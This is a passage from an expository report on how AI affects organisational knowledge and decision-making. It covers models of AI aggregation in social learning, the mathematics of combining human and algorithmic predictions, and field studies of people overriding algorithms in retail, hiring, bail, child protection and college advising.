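Both sides mention Sam Altman's prediction of a billion-dollar company with one employee. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take it as a sign of concentration, while Goldfarb thinks it could equally be a sign of radical decentralisation. Such a company would concentrate sales, but it would have no local managers to overrule. Researchers therefore need to record who decides things such as prices, stock and working hours before and after a firm adopts AI. They would also need to compare these firms with similar ones that did not adopt it, since a firm may buy the software because it has already decided to centralise.

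Related studies of older technology have found different effects. *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture*, a US Census Bureau working paper, compared 2010 with 2015 across more than 25,000 manufacturing plants. Where headquarters decided which data to gather, local managers tended to have less authority. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* reports that firms that adopted tools for organising shared work in teams later hired fewer managers per worker and became more decentralised. The effect may depend on whether a tool mainly helps headquarters see what its branches are doing or mainly helps staff coordinate among themselves, and the same language model can do either.

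Franchises would be a good test of which way AI moves knowledge. If it mainly moves knowledge from outlets to head office, franchise contracts should leave franchisees fewer choices after a chain adopts it, and chains should buy back more of their outlets. If it mainly moves knowledge from head office to franchisees, more of them should leave when their contracts end, and the independent cafés they open should survive longer than such cafés used to.

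### When an AI system learns from people who learn from it

In the café model, headquarters can copy knowledge without altering it. That is less realistic for a system that learns from what people write and believe, because its answers also change what they believe. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this feedback loop mathematically.

The analysis starts from a standard model of social learning, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, in which everyone is trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each person receives one independent, equally reliable clue at the start and none later. People then repeatedly replace their estimate with a weighted average of the estimates of those they listen to, until they all agree. The best possible answer is the simple average of all the original clues, and the "learning gap" is the distance between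 that average and the final consensus.

Acemoglu and colleagues then add an AI system that collects everyone's beliefs and reports a summary back to them:

new output = ρ × old output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of current beliefs

A low ρ means the system updates quickly. The weights describe how much each group contributes to the training data. People differ in how much they rely on the output.

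The main result concerns a majority and a minority who mostly listen to their own group. Without AI, the majority's clues get more influence than its numbers justify. The right training weights could correct this, but the designers don't know exactly how segregated the groups are or who relies on the system. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore look for weights that improve on having no AI in every case within a given range. They prove that a range of such weights exists when the system's updating speed, ρ, is below a threshold, and that practically none exist when it is above.

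Their formula shows why. Suppose the majority makes up two-thirds of the population, and people are 40 times as likely to listen to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. Without AI, the majority's clues get 79% of the influence on the final consensus, when they should get 67%. The AI's training data represent both groups in proportion to their size. The table gives the majority's share of influence once the AI is in use.

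| Who relies on the system | Fast updating (ρ = 0.1) | Slow updating (ρ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority 90%, minority 10% | 39% | 66% |
| Majority 10%, minority 90% | 89% | 68% |

When the system updates quickly, the same training data push the consensus too far in one direction or the other, depending on who uses the system, and both results are worse than having no AI. For example, when the majority relies on the system and the minority mostly ignores it, the minority's beliefs barely move while the majority keeps adjusting to a summary that includes those beliefs. A slow system stays close to its first summary, made when everyone's clues were still independent. The bad results occur only when reliance is uneven and segregation is strong, and the proof covers a range of cases that includes both conditions.

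Reweighting the data does not reliably solve the problem. If the majority gets much more weight than its numbers justify, the AI always makes learning worse, and the harm grows as segregation increases. When people rely on the system only lightly, giving the minority extra weight improves learning at moderate levels of segregation but harms it when segregation is very low or very high.

Fast updating has only drawbacks in this model because the unknown number never changes. A workplace system may still need current data. A hospital's free beds, for example, change by the hour, and a system that reads the bed count directly is not learning from beliefs it has influenced. The warning applies when a company retrains an AI model on reports or forecasts that staff wrote with the model's help.

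Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global aggregator with several local ones. They assume two groups, each with first-hand knowledge of a different one of two topics. Each local aggregator covers one topic and learns only from the group that knows about it. That group also relies on the aggregator more than the other group does. Under these assumptions, local aggregators bring the consensus closer to the truth on both topics than having no aggregator. Replacing them with a global one makes learning worse on at least one topic.

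A global aggregator must do worse than local aggregators on at least one of the two topics. On each topic, the informed group should have all the influence. But a global aggregator uses the same training weights for both topics, and people rely on it equally for both, so the two informed groups' shares of influence must add up to 100%. If one group gets 70% on its own topic, the other gets only 30% on its own. The two shares also add up to 100% without any aggregator. Local aggregators raise both shares, so their total is above 100%.

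The result depends on the global system using the same weights for every topic. The proof wouldn't cover a system that gave nurses more weight on questions about wards and drivers more weight on questions about roads. Language models may learn to do some of this, though it's harder when the text doesn't show who has first-hand knowledge. The proof also assumes that uninformed people start with an estimate of zero and that others average it in as if it were informative, whereas in reality people often say they don't know. The result is a good reason to keep track of where information came from, but it doesn't show that every ward needs its own AI.

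### What copying knowledge leaves out

A copy of what a manager knows is out of date once she learns something new, even if her company has managed to record everything else.

Better data collection solves part of the problem. Sales records will soon show that customers have stopped buying soup, but not how a dish would sell if nobody has put it on the menu, so someone has to try it first. Headquarters could run trials in hundreds of cafés, and for a dish with broad appeal it would learn faster than any manager could. It is less likely to discover a dish that sells on only one street, because it would need a reason to try that dish there. A manager whose job is only to carry out the plan cannot try it either. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that local decisions may have the advantage in periods of turbulence and innovation.

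The manager also needs a reason to go on learning. In the café example, central ownership with λ at 2 gave her a stronger incentive than owning the café herself. But that assumes her new effort benefits the business only while she remains part of it. If a system records what she learns as she learns it, headquarters could keep the benefit and replace her. The extra hour would then add nothing to her bargaining position, and her reward for it could fall from £20 to nothing. She would have good reason to stop making the effort or to keep what she learned to herself, so headquarters would get little beyond the knowledge it already owned.

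Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn in their conclusion that centralisation may weaken people's incentive to invest in their own skills, but the formal model leaves out this danger. The Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises a related model, discussed in a later section, in which people who rely on AI learn less and so add less to shared knowledge.

An employer could restore some of the incentive by giving the manager a share of her café's profits, or by paying her for what she contributes to the system. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention, but do not endorse, proposals to treat data as paid labour. Payment works best for contributions that can be counted, such as a corrected forecast. An hour spent talking to customers is harder to price when neither side knows whether she will learn anything useful. Letting her keep some decisions, and some of the profit when they turn out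 well, rewards that hour without anyone having to value it in advance.

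## When a person's judgement improves on a prediction

The psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas in the 1950s, gave the standard example of a justified override. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to be worth including, and the observer is plainly right to ignore its prediction. The case of the dying father is similar, because the roster program could apply all its rules correctly and still be wrong about Thursday night.

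### How strong an exception needs to be

Suppose the formula gives the man a 90% chance of going out, or odds of nine to one. By Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability, a new fact should reverse that prediction only if it is more than nine times as common on evenings when he stays home as on evenings when he goes out. A broken leg easily meets this standard.

Now suppose the observer has noticed only that the man looked tired at lunch. The man looks tired before 60% of the evenings he stays in and 30% of the evenings he goes out. Looking tired is therefore twice as common before an evening at home, so the odds that he will go out fall from nine to one to four and a half to one, which is an 82% chance. An observer who overrides the formula whenever the man looks tired will be wrong about four times in five, even though tiredness is evidence that he will stay in.

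Hardly anyone breaks a leg, but almost every case has some detail like the tiredness, so people who look for exceptions will find too many. They also get little feedback that would correct them. After moving a nurse off Thursday night, the ward manager never finds out how the night would have gone under the original roster. Overconfidence makes the problem worse. In research on fact-checking, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people responded too little to an AI's predictions, more because they overrated the precision of their own information than because they distrusted the AI. The next section covers field studies of how often real overrides turn out to be right.

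### Weighting two estimates

If a prediction is a number, a person can also move their own estimate part of the way towards it. Suppose an AI system and the ward manager each estimate how many beds the ward will need tomorrow. Both estimates are unbiased, meaning they are right on average, and their errors are independent. The variance of an unbiased estimate is its average squared error. It is 4 for the AI and 9 for the manager, so the AI is typically off by about two beds and the manager by about three.

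If the final estimate gives the AI's figure a weight of *w* and the manager's a weight of 1 − *w*, its variance is

*w*² × AI variance + (1 − *w*)² × human variance

This is smallest when each estimate's weight is proportional to one divided by its variance. The AI's weight is then

*w* = human variance / (AI variance + human variance)

In this example, the AI's estimate gets a weight of 9/13, or about 69%, and the combined estimate has a variance of about 2.8, compared with 4 for the AI alone. The manager is the worse forecaster, but including her estimate still helps because her errors partly cancel the AI's.

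Then a nearby hospital starts sending ambulances elsewhere at irregular hours. The AI has no information about the diversions, and its variance rises to 25. The manager hears about them by phone, so her variance stays at 9. The right weight for the AI falls to 9/34, or about 26%, and the best combined variance is about 6.6. If she keeps the old weight of 69%, the variance is about 12.8, which is worse than the 9 she would get by ignoring the AI.

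The AI's estimate is still useful after the change, but her own estimates suffer when she misjudges how useful it is. With these figures, once the variance of the AI's errors passes 17, a typical error of just over four beds, keeping the old weight is worse than ignoring the AI. If the AI's forecasts look the same as before, she has to notice for herself that they have become less accurate.

The formula does not deal with errors that all go in one direction. When the hospital in the earlier example opened a day clinic, the model's forecast was eight beds too high. Anyone who knows about such an error should subtract it before averaging.

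### Giving advice the same weight every time

The right weight can also differ from one prediction to the next, depending on what the person knows about each. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, tested whether people adjust for this. They expected to find what they call naïve advice weighting, in which people average their own prediction with the algorithm's using a constant weight, whether or not they have valuable private information (relevant facts that the algorithm lacks).

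Suppose an algorithm forecasts that a shop will sell 100 units of each of two products. The shopkeeper knows that a local festival will add 40 to lemonade sales, so her own forecast for lemonade is 140. She knows nothing special about soap, and her rough guess for it is 80. If she averages each of her forecasts with the algorithm's, she gets 120 for lemonade and 90 for soap, when she should have chosen 140 and 100. She has followed the algorithm too closely on lemonade, where she had information it lacked, and not closely enough on soap.

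In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's predictions in view. Balakrishnan and colleagues found the bias they had expected, and it increased prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, the researchers tried "feature transparency", which means telling users what information the algorithm takes into account, even if its workings stay hidden. This reduced error by 25%. A shopkeeper who can see whether the algorithm takes festivals into account can tell whether to add the full 40 for lemonade or nothing.

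In a third experiment, researchers discouraged averaging altogether and steered participants towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm. Error fell by 34%. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* gives a theoretical reason why this should work. It proposes asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for what only they know, instead of asking for their own forecast. The shopkeeper's own forecast for lemonade contains her knowledge of the festival, but also her errors about ordinary demand, which the algorithm estimates better than she does. The paper proves, in simplified models, that the adjustment question leads to more accurate predictions when people's judgements contain random error.

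This remedy suits facts like the festival, where a person can put a number on the effect. It is harder to apply to the manager's impression of the newly qualified nurse. She could say that he isn't ready, but she would struggle to say how far the program should mark him down, or whether her impression comes partly from things the program already counts, such as his short service.

### When two can do better than either alone

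A person and an AI achieve *complementarity* when they do better together than either does alone. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi worked out when this is mathematically possible in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022). They sorted cases into types and assumed that, on each type, the error of a person using the AI lies between the person's own error and the AI's.

In their example, doctors and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. The patients are split evenly between two types. The types might differ in the quality of their data, so the table lists them as patients with complete and incomplete records. It shows the average error in grades.

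| | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Weight on the doctor | Doctor using the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete records | 1.15 | 0.20 | 25% | 0.44 |
| Incomplete records | 0.35 | 0.80 | 75% | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.45 |

The doctor is less accurate than the algorithm overall, but using both gives a smaller error than using the algorithm alone, because the doctor relies on the algorithm mainly where it is accurate. If the doctor gave the algorithm a weight of 50% for every patient, the average error would be 0.625, which is higher than the algorithm's. In another of Donahue and colleagues' examples, with the same overall averages, a doctor who trusts the algorithm for the wrong patients has an error of 0.79, which is higher than the doctor's error without it.

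Under these assumptions, complementarity is impossible if the algorithm is at least as good as the person on every type of case, or the other way round. It is also impossible if the person gives the algorithm the same weight on every type. For an algorithm that is better on average, complementarity requires that

(person's average error − algorithm's average error) × average weight on the person < covariance

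The covariance measures how closely the weight on the person follows the person's advantage over the algorithm across types of case. In the table, the left side is 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125, and the covariance is 0.175. The difference, 0.05, is the amount by which the doctor using the algorithm beats the algorithm alone. The larger the algorithm's average lead, the better the person has to be at recognising when it is likely to be wrong. The person and the algorithm don't need opposite strengths, because both can find the same patients difficult as long as the gap between them varies enough.

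A fixed weight of 69% beat both forecasters in the bed forecasts. This does not contradict the result about constant weights, because Donahue and colleagues assume that errors cannot cancel. If the doctor grades a patient 3, the algorithm's grade is 5 and the correct grade is 4, the average is better than either grade, but their model does not allow for this. Their conditions are therefore most useful for decisions such as whether to admit a patient, where the doctor has to choose yes or no and cannot take an average.

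They also found that, under the same assumptions, whenever a combination achieves complementarity, its predictions for at least one type of case are no better, or are worse, than those of the person working alone. In the table, the error for patients with incomplete records rises from 0.35 to 0.46. If most of those patients belonged to one ethnic group or were recent immigrants, a hospital might reasonably reject the arrangement even though it reduces the average error.

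### When the AI repeats what the person already knows

The bed forecasts depended on independent errors, but a person and an AI often rely on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows how much independence can matter with a medical example. One person in a thousand has a disease. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't. Given only the doctor's flag, a patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If the AI also flags the patient, based on evidence independent of the doctor's, the chance rises to 83.1%.

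But suppose the AI reached its answer from the same signs in the same X-ray. Its agreement then adds nothing, and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the AI's flag as an independent second opinion will put the chance at 83%. Treating related evidence as independent is called *correlation neglect*.

Amin and colleagues built a model to work out when this mistake makes AI advice harmful. They treat the evidence about an unknown number as a large pool of small, equally informative clues. The person and the AI each have some of the clues. The *overlap*, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

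A person who knew the overlap could discount the repeated clues, and the AI's advice would never do harm. In the model, however, the person weights everything by its precision (one divided by its variance), as the ward manager did with the bed forecasts, and so counts the shared clues twice. Write τ₀ for the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H for that of the person's clues and τ_A for that of the AI's. The person's average squared error with the AI's help is

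1/*T* + 2λτ_A/*T*², where *T* = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The person's error without the AI is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H). The term 1/*T* would be the error if the AI had only new clues, and the other term is the error that overlap adds.

A weak AI reduces the error by about τ_A/(τ₀ + τ_H)² through the 1/*T* term, but the penalty adds back 2λ times that amount. The two effects cancel when the overlap λ is one half. If the overlap is smaller, an AI of any strength improves the person's decisions. If it is larger, the AI makes them worse until its precision exceeds (2λ − 1)(τ₀ + τ_H).

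Suppose τ₀ and τ_H are both 1, so the person's error alone is 0.50. Advice from an AI with half the person's precision lowers that error to 0.43 if the overlap is 20%, but raises it to 0.53 if the overlap is 80%. At 80%, the advice reduces the person's error only once the AI is more accurate than the person, and by then the AI alone is more accurate than the person with its advice. With these values of τ₀ and τ_H, the same is true at any overlap above 75%, so complementarity is impossible above that level.

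An AI's score when it works alone is therefore a poor guide to its value as an adviser, because a new version may have improved mainly at things the person already knew. Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap between what the AI knows and what the person knows should stay roughly constant as AI improves, as long as each version draws on the same kind of sources, though new sensors or newly opened records could change it.

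They conclude that automation will eventually be best everywhere unless people learn to use AI better. This goes further than the model supports, because the AI alone becomes the best option only after it has more clues than the person. Where much of the relevant knowledge never reaches a computer, as with the ward manager's staff, the AI may run out of clues it can access before then.

The model is theoretical, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real work to future research. There is some evidence that people make the mistake. Nikhil Agarwal and three colleagues found that radiologists ignored the correlation between their own information and the AI's predictions, but also gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own. *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the abstract of their working paper.

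These two mistakes partly offset each other, because someone who discounts the AI also discounts the clues it repeats. By the same algebra, a person who gives a weak AI only half the weight its accuracy justifies benefits from it at any overlap below three quarters. The threshold of one half is exact only for people whose only mistake is neglecting the overlap.

Agarwal's radiology paper nevertheless concluded that, unless radiologists could overcome these mistakes, it was usually best to give a case either to the radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. The later fact-checking research came to a similar view. Agarwal and Moehring found that the best policy left cases to the AI when it was confident and passed the uncertain ones to people, and that also showing people the AI's predictions added a negligible benefit. (A later section discusses how to design such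 a division of work.)

Amin and colleagues suggest instead training AI to predict what people miss, and designing interfaces that separate new information from what the user already has. This would help users account for evidence they share with the AI, much as the transparency in Balakrishnan and colleagues' study helped people account for private information. In both cases, users need to know what the AI's answer is based on, which a confidence percentage does not show.

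### Testing whether experts know something extra

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) explains why comparing a person's accuracy with an algorithm's can be a misleading way to decide whether to keep the person in the loop. Suppose an outcome depends on two facts. The algorithm has only the first, but uses it precisely. The expert sees both, but treats each as either "high" or "low", and is also swayed by irrelevant things. (The paper cites a finding that judges gave juveniles longer sentences after Louisiana State University's football team unexpectedly lost.) The algorithm may well be more accurate, but the expert's judgement still contains information about the second fact, which the algorithm lacks.

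They test for that information by comparing cases with identical inputs, which the algorithm cannot tell apart. If experts know nothing relevant beyond those inputs, their judgements among these cases should be unrelated to the outcomes. Formally, they test whether *Y* and *Ŷ* are independent given *X*, where *X* is the algorithm's inputs, *Y* is the outcome and *Ŷ* is the expert's prediction.

Suppose a hospital finds 100 pairs of emergency patients, where the two patients in each pair are identical on everything the algorithm uses. In 90 pairs, the doctors made the same decision about both patients or both patients had the same outcome, so these pairs provide no evidence either way. In the other ten, the doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and exactly one of the two turned out to need hospital care. If the doctors had no extra information, they would have admitted the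 patient who needed care in about half of these ten pairs, but they did so in nine. A fair coin gives nine or more heads in ten tosses only about 1% of the time, so the hospital has good evidence that its doctors use information the algorithm lacks.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to one of three US hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors commonly assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for measures such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a decision to send a patient home as wrong if the patient died or had to be readmitted within 30 days.

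By this standard, the doctors were right for 55% of patients. They admitted 86%, although only about 42% had one of these outcomes. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right for 60% of patients and caught 98% of those who needed care, compared with the doctors' 99%. A hospital that looked only at these figures might use the score alone to decide whom to admit.

The test, however, suggested that the doctors were using information the score leaves out. Alur and colleagues found 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine of the score's inputs. Swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have made the results worse in 42 pairs and better in only two. When the researchers made such swaps at random 1,000 times, the swapped decisions almost never matched the doctors' actual accuracy. A doctor can ask, for instance, whether a patient takes blood thinners,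 which make severe bleeding more likely but are not part of the score.

The result shows that the doctors had useful information beyond the nine inputs, but other computer systems might have it too. If a patient's record lists blood thinners, a better model could take that into account without a doctor's help. The test also doesn't measure how useful the extra information is. In 956 of the 1,000 pairs, a swap would have made no difference.

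A more serious limit is that the test does not account for how decisions can affect outcomes. In the bleeding study, an urgent procedure in hospital counted as evidence that the patient had needed admission. A similar patient who was sent home and recovered counted as not having needed it, even if a specialist would have operated on the same bleed in hospital. This could make the doctors look better than they were at telling which patients needed admission. The worry is smaller because a specialist, not the emergency doctor who admitted the patient, usually decided on the procedure.

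The method also needs many closely matched cases. With nine simple inputs, identical patients are easy to find, but no two patients have identical full medical records. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) therefore extends the idea to cases that "look the same" to predictive algorithms, even if some details differ. Its method uses human judgement only for groups of cases where that judgement improves on the algorithm. The researchers found that algorithms often beat people on average, but that people could still improve the predictions for particular cases, which the researchers could identify in advance.

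*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) points out that experts can add to the predictions of a limited class of models in two ways. They may have information that is missing from the data, or they may use the same data but apply a rule that no model in the class can express. A more flexible model might replace an expert who only has a better rule, but not one who knows something a patient said that was never recorded.

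Even if the test finds nothing, the experts may know something that it had too few comparable cases to detect. Alur and colleagues also warn against treating such a result as a recommendation to automate, because people may want a human to decide for reasons other than accuracy. The test also cannot show whether a single override was right. With enough similar shifts, a hospital could learn whether its managers' changes to rosters generally carry information that the program lacks, but not whether this manager was right about this nurse on Thursday night.

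## What happened when people could overrule or select AI advice

Managers' changes may carry extra information, but a hospital will also want to know whether patients and staff end up better off. Some researchers who study this in real workplaces measure the value of people's discretion by comparing their overrides with what would have happened if everyone had followed the tool. Others measure the value of the tool itself by comparing people who have it with people who don't. One value can be positive while the other is negative. For example, a ward could run better with the roster program than without it even if every one of the manager's overrides was a mistake.

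### Merchants and hiring managers

Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020) describes an experiment at a retailer of car spare parts. A data-driven tool recommended how to stock products, and the company's merchants could override it, since they might have information it lacked. Overall, their overrides significantly reduced profitability. But the merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining products.

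Distribution shift could explain the pattern. A part for a recently launched car has a short sales history, from a time when few of those cars needed repairs. A merchant who talks to garages may hear that demand is rising before the sales figures show it. A brake pad for a ten-year-old car has years of sales data, so the merchant has less to add.

But the merchants may simply have liked to order more than the tool advised. They would then have done better than the tool while sales were growing and worse afterwards, even if they knew nothing special about any product. In that case, the retailer could get the same benefit by raising the tool's forecasts for new products, and would not need the merchants' judgement.

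Hiring managers seem more likely to know something extra, since they can meet the applicant. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. According to *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, managers learned only whether an applicant was in the highest-scoring, middle or lowest group. The firms encouraged managers to consider this but let them decide. Because the firms brought in the test gradually, the researchers could compare hires made with and without it. They used time in the job as their measure of quality and found that testing increased it by about 15%.

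That figure shows that managers with the test did better than managers without it. To find out whether the managers' discretion helped, the researchers looked at exceptions, cases in which a manager hired someone from the middle group instead of the top group. If managers made exceptions because they knew something, those who made more exceptions should have hired people at least as good as those hired by other managers. But among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who made more exceptions ended up with worse hires. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that managers often overruled the test because of bias or mistakes.

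This comparison is between managers, so it doesn't show that every exception was wrong. A manager who makes two exceptions a year may be right both times. The managers' main duty was to fill vacancies, which may have been part of the problem. An unfilled post causes trouble immediately, while a poor hire may not resign for months, and by then the manager may not connect the resignation with the exception.

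### Bail judges

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant may go home until the trial, and on what conditions. In some courts, an algorithm predicts how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit another offence, and recommends a decision.

It is hard to tell whether a judge was right to overrule an algorithm's recommendation, because if the judge detains someone, nobody finds out how that person would have behaved if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed methods for estimating the accuracy of overrides despite this gap, and applied them to judges' decisions in one US city from October 2016 onwards. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random.

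Suppose the algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants, 15 of whom would miss court or offend again. A judge who detained 20 of the 100 at random would, on average, detain three of those 15 and 17 people who would have done neither. A judge with useful private information should be able to pick out more than three. By this kind of standard, most judges in the study did no better than random selection.

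The other 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it, and their overrides were fairer and more accurate. A court that looked only at the average would conclude that discretion does harm, and might take it away from the few judges who use it well. To identify those judges, the court would need a record of how each judge's overrides turned out. It would also need to check that the same judges kept doing well in later cases, since among many judges a few will have a good record by luck.

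Judges may also override or follow an algorithm for reasons that have little to do with information. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright argues that a recommendation has an effect separate from the prediction behind it, and that it may work by changing the consequences of a decision for the judge. If a defendant commits another crime after being released, the judge can point to the algorithm's advice only if it recommended release.

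Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied judges facing competitive partisan elections. Shortly before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and soon afterwards they returned to their usual practice. Judges are unlikely to have less private information about defendants just before an election, so at least some of their usual overrides must have depended on how much a mistake would harm the judge.

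Pretrial misconduct hardly changed when the judges followed the algorithm more closely. This seems at odds with the finding that most overrides are harmful, because detaining more high-risk defendants should have prevented some offences. The extra detentions may have been too few to affect the overall rate.

### Social workers with a risk score

Child protection provides stronger evidence that people can use a tool well without simply following its advice. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studies a large county in Colorado, where teachers, police officers, doctors and others phone a hotline about children who may be suffering abuse or neglect. The next weekday morning, a team of about five social workers reads the report, looks up the family's records and decides within minutes whether to send an investigator. The teams investigate about 30% of cases. Most other families receive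 no visit, and many never learn that anyone reported them.

The county's tool predicts how likely a child is to enter foster care within two years and shows the result as a score from 1 to 20. A score of 1 means a chance of less than 0.5%, a score of 15 means 14% and a score of 20 means 48%. The developers trained the tool on about 500,000 past referrals. Its AUC, the measure used earlier for the sepsis models, is 0.76.

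The tool relies mostly on the family's past contact with child protection. The text of new calls does not go to the state's servers, so the tool has no information about the current allegation, which the team has just heard read aloud. Before the trial, the county used examples to train staff not to decide by the score alone. If a caller clearly alleges sexual abuse, state law requires an investigation even if the child has no history and a low score. A child with a long history may score high, but the team shouldn't send an investigator if the new call describes nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect.

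From November 2020 to March 2022, a computer randomly chose the households for which teams could see the score. The trial covered 4,681 children, and families reported again stayed in the same group. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the discussions where it was available. Grimon and Mills measured harm using statewide hospital records, which the tool's developers did not have. Their harm index combined six kinds of visit, including injuries, emergencies and visits that good care at home might have prevented. The index is a better measure than foster-care placements, which partly depend on the agency's own decisions.

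When teams had the score, children's hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%. The harm index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (a common measure of how widely results vary). For comparison, children who went into foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than the others. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference in the index at least this large about 5% of the time, so the result is not beyond doubt. Grimon and Mills also excluded 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings where staff did not use the tool, although an earlier draft had included them. The exclusion is sensible, but when a result is this close to the usual threshold, such choices can affect whether it counts as statistically significant.

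With the score, teams chose different children to investigate at a given level of risk, but they did not investigate more families or a larger share of the high-scoring ones. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6% when teams did not. The investigators were not given the score, so they are unlikely to have found more injuries just by looking harder.

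The clearest difference was among children who scored 20 but whom the team decided not to investigate. Their later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average without the tool, and about 0.1 above it with the tool. The teams still chose not to investigate many high-scoring children, but they had become better at recognising which of them were safe.

Grimon and Mills analysed the notes from the meetings to find out how. When teams had the score, they appeared to pay more attention to family structure and to changes in the family's circumstances. The benefits were concentrated in the more complicated referrals, including those where staff expressed uncertainty. The researchers suggest that the score saved teams the effort of working through a family's history, so they could think about what the new allegation meant in light of that history.

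Staff could already look up nearly everything the tool used, but they had only minutes for each family and may have learned things from the score that they hadn't taken in from the files. In the model by Amin and colleagues, advice can make decisions worse when it repeats what a person already knows, but that doesn't necessarily include everything the person could look up.

Staff may also have been judging whether a visit would help, while the tool predicted only risk. A child with a score of 20 might belong to a family that social workers already know well, where one more investigator would change little. A child with a lower score might be in a situation that had suddenly worsened. Grimon and Mills think this explanation best fits their results, though they did not observe the teams' reasoning directly.

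### Would the score have done better without the social workers?

The trial compared teams with and without the tool. It had no group in which the score alone determined who was investigated, because state law sometimes requires an investigation regardless of the score. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores.

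When the team and this rule agreed about a child, the researchers used the recorded outcome. For children the team visited but who would not have been visited under the rule, they assumed that cancelling the visit would have done no harm, which favours the algorithm. For children who would have been visited only under the rule, they tried a range of assumptions about how much a visit would help.

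Even with these favourable assumptions, the algorithm did slightly worse than teams using the score, as long as the assumed benefit of a visit was realistic, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Grimon and Mills conclude that teams using the score would outperform automation. This is plausible, because an automatic rule would probably do worse in practice than in its best case, but the trial did not measure how one would do in practice.

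The tool also reduced a racial gap in whom the teams investigated. Without it, Black children with below-average scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores, but the rates were similar when teams had the tool. The trial included only about 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

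*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second trial, which covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors saw a risk score next to the usual case records and kept the final decision. The children with the highest predicted risk received more services and foster-care placements, and little changed for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial gaps had widened.

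In Northampton, staff intervened more where the score was high, while in Colorado they did not. Both trials support showing staff a score, but they suggest it helps in different ways. Colorado staff used the score mainly to make better use of other information, and that result may depend on how those teams worked. Northampton's outcome, later reports, is also less direct than hospital records, because a report requires someone to notice a problem and call, whereas hospital records show treatment a child received.

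### College advisors

A risk score can identify who may need help without showing what kind of help they need. Georgia State University gave 520 students who entered in 2016 an intensive advising programme, with software that flagged students at academic risk, regular reviews of their degree plans and follow-up from specially trained advisors. Another 517 students received ordinary advising. In the intensive programme, software alerts prompted some conversations, but the advisor chose what to suggest.

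After four years, students in the programme had grades 0.16 points higher on average and had earned six more credits. After six years, their graduation rate was 7% higher. Assignment was random, so these differences are good evidence that the programme worked at Georgia State. But none of the other 10 institutions in the wider trial showed a significant benefit.

Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, tried to find out how much the advisors' own knowledge contributed. They had records of 5,269 meetings, in which advisors chose from a list of 20 interventions, such as correcting a student's schedule or sending the student to see an instructor, and 1,888 comments written by advisors. In an example based on a real case, a student had a medical condition that made walking long distances hard. The advisor found courses that suited the student's interests and met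 in nearby classrooms, and the student got high grades that term. An alert based on grades and enrolment records would not have included the student's difficulty with walking.

Schechtman and colleagues call an intervention *expertly targeted* if it improves the student's results, the advisor chose it because of information the algorithm lacked, and it helps students in that situation more than it would help others. If having classrooms close together raised every student's grades by the same amount, the advisor's suggestion would have been useful, but knowing about the medical condition would not have mattered.

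They then used a version of the test that Alur and colleagues had applied to emergency doctors. They checked whether students with similar administrative data later had different results depending on whether they received a particular intervention. Five interventions passed the test at the 5% level. About one test in 20 passes at that level by luck, so one or more of the five could be a false alarm.

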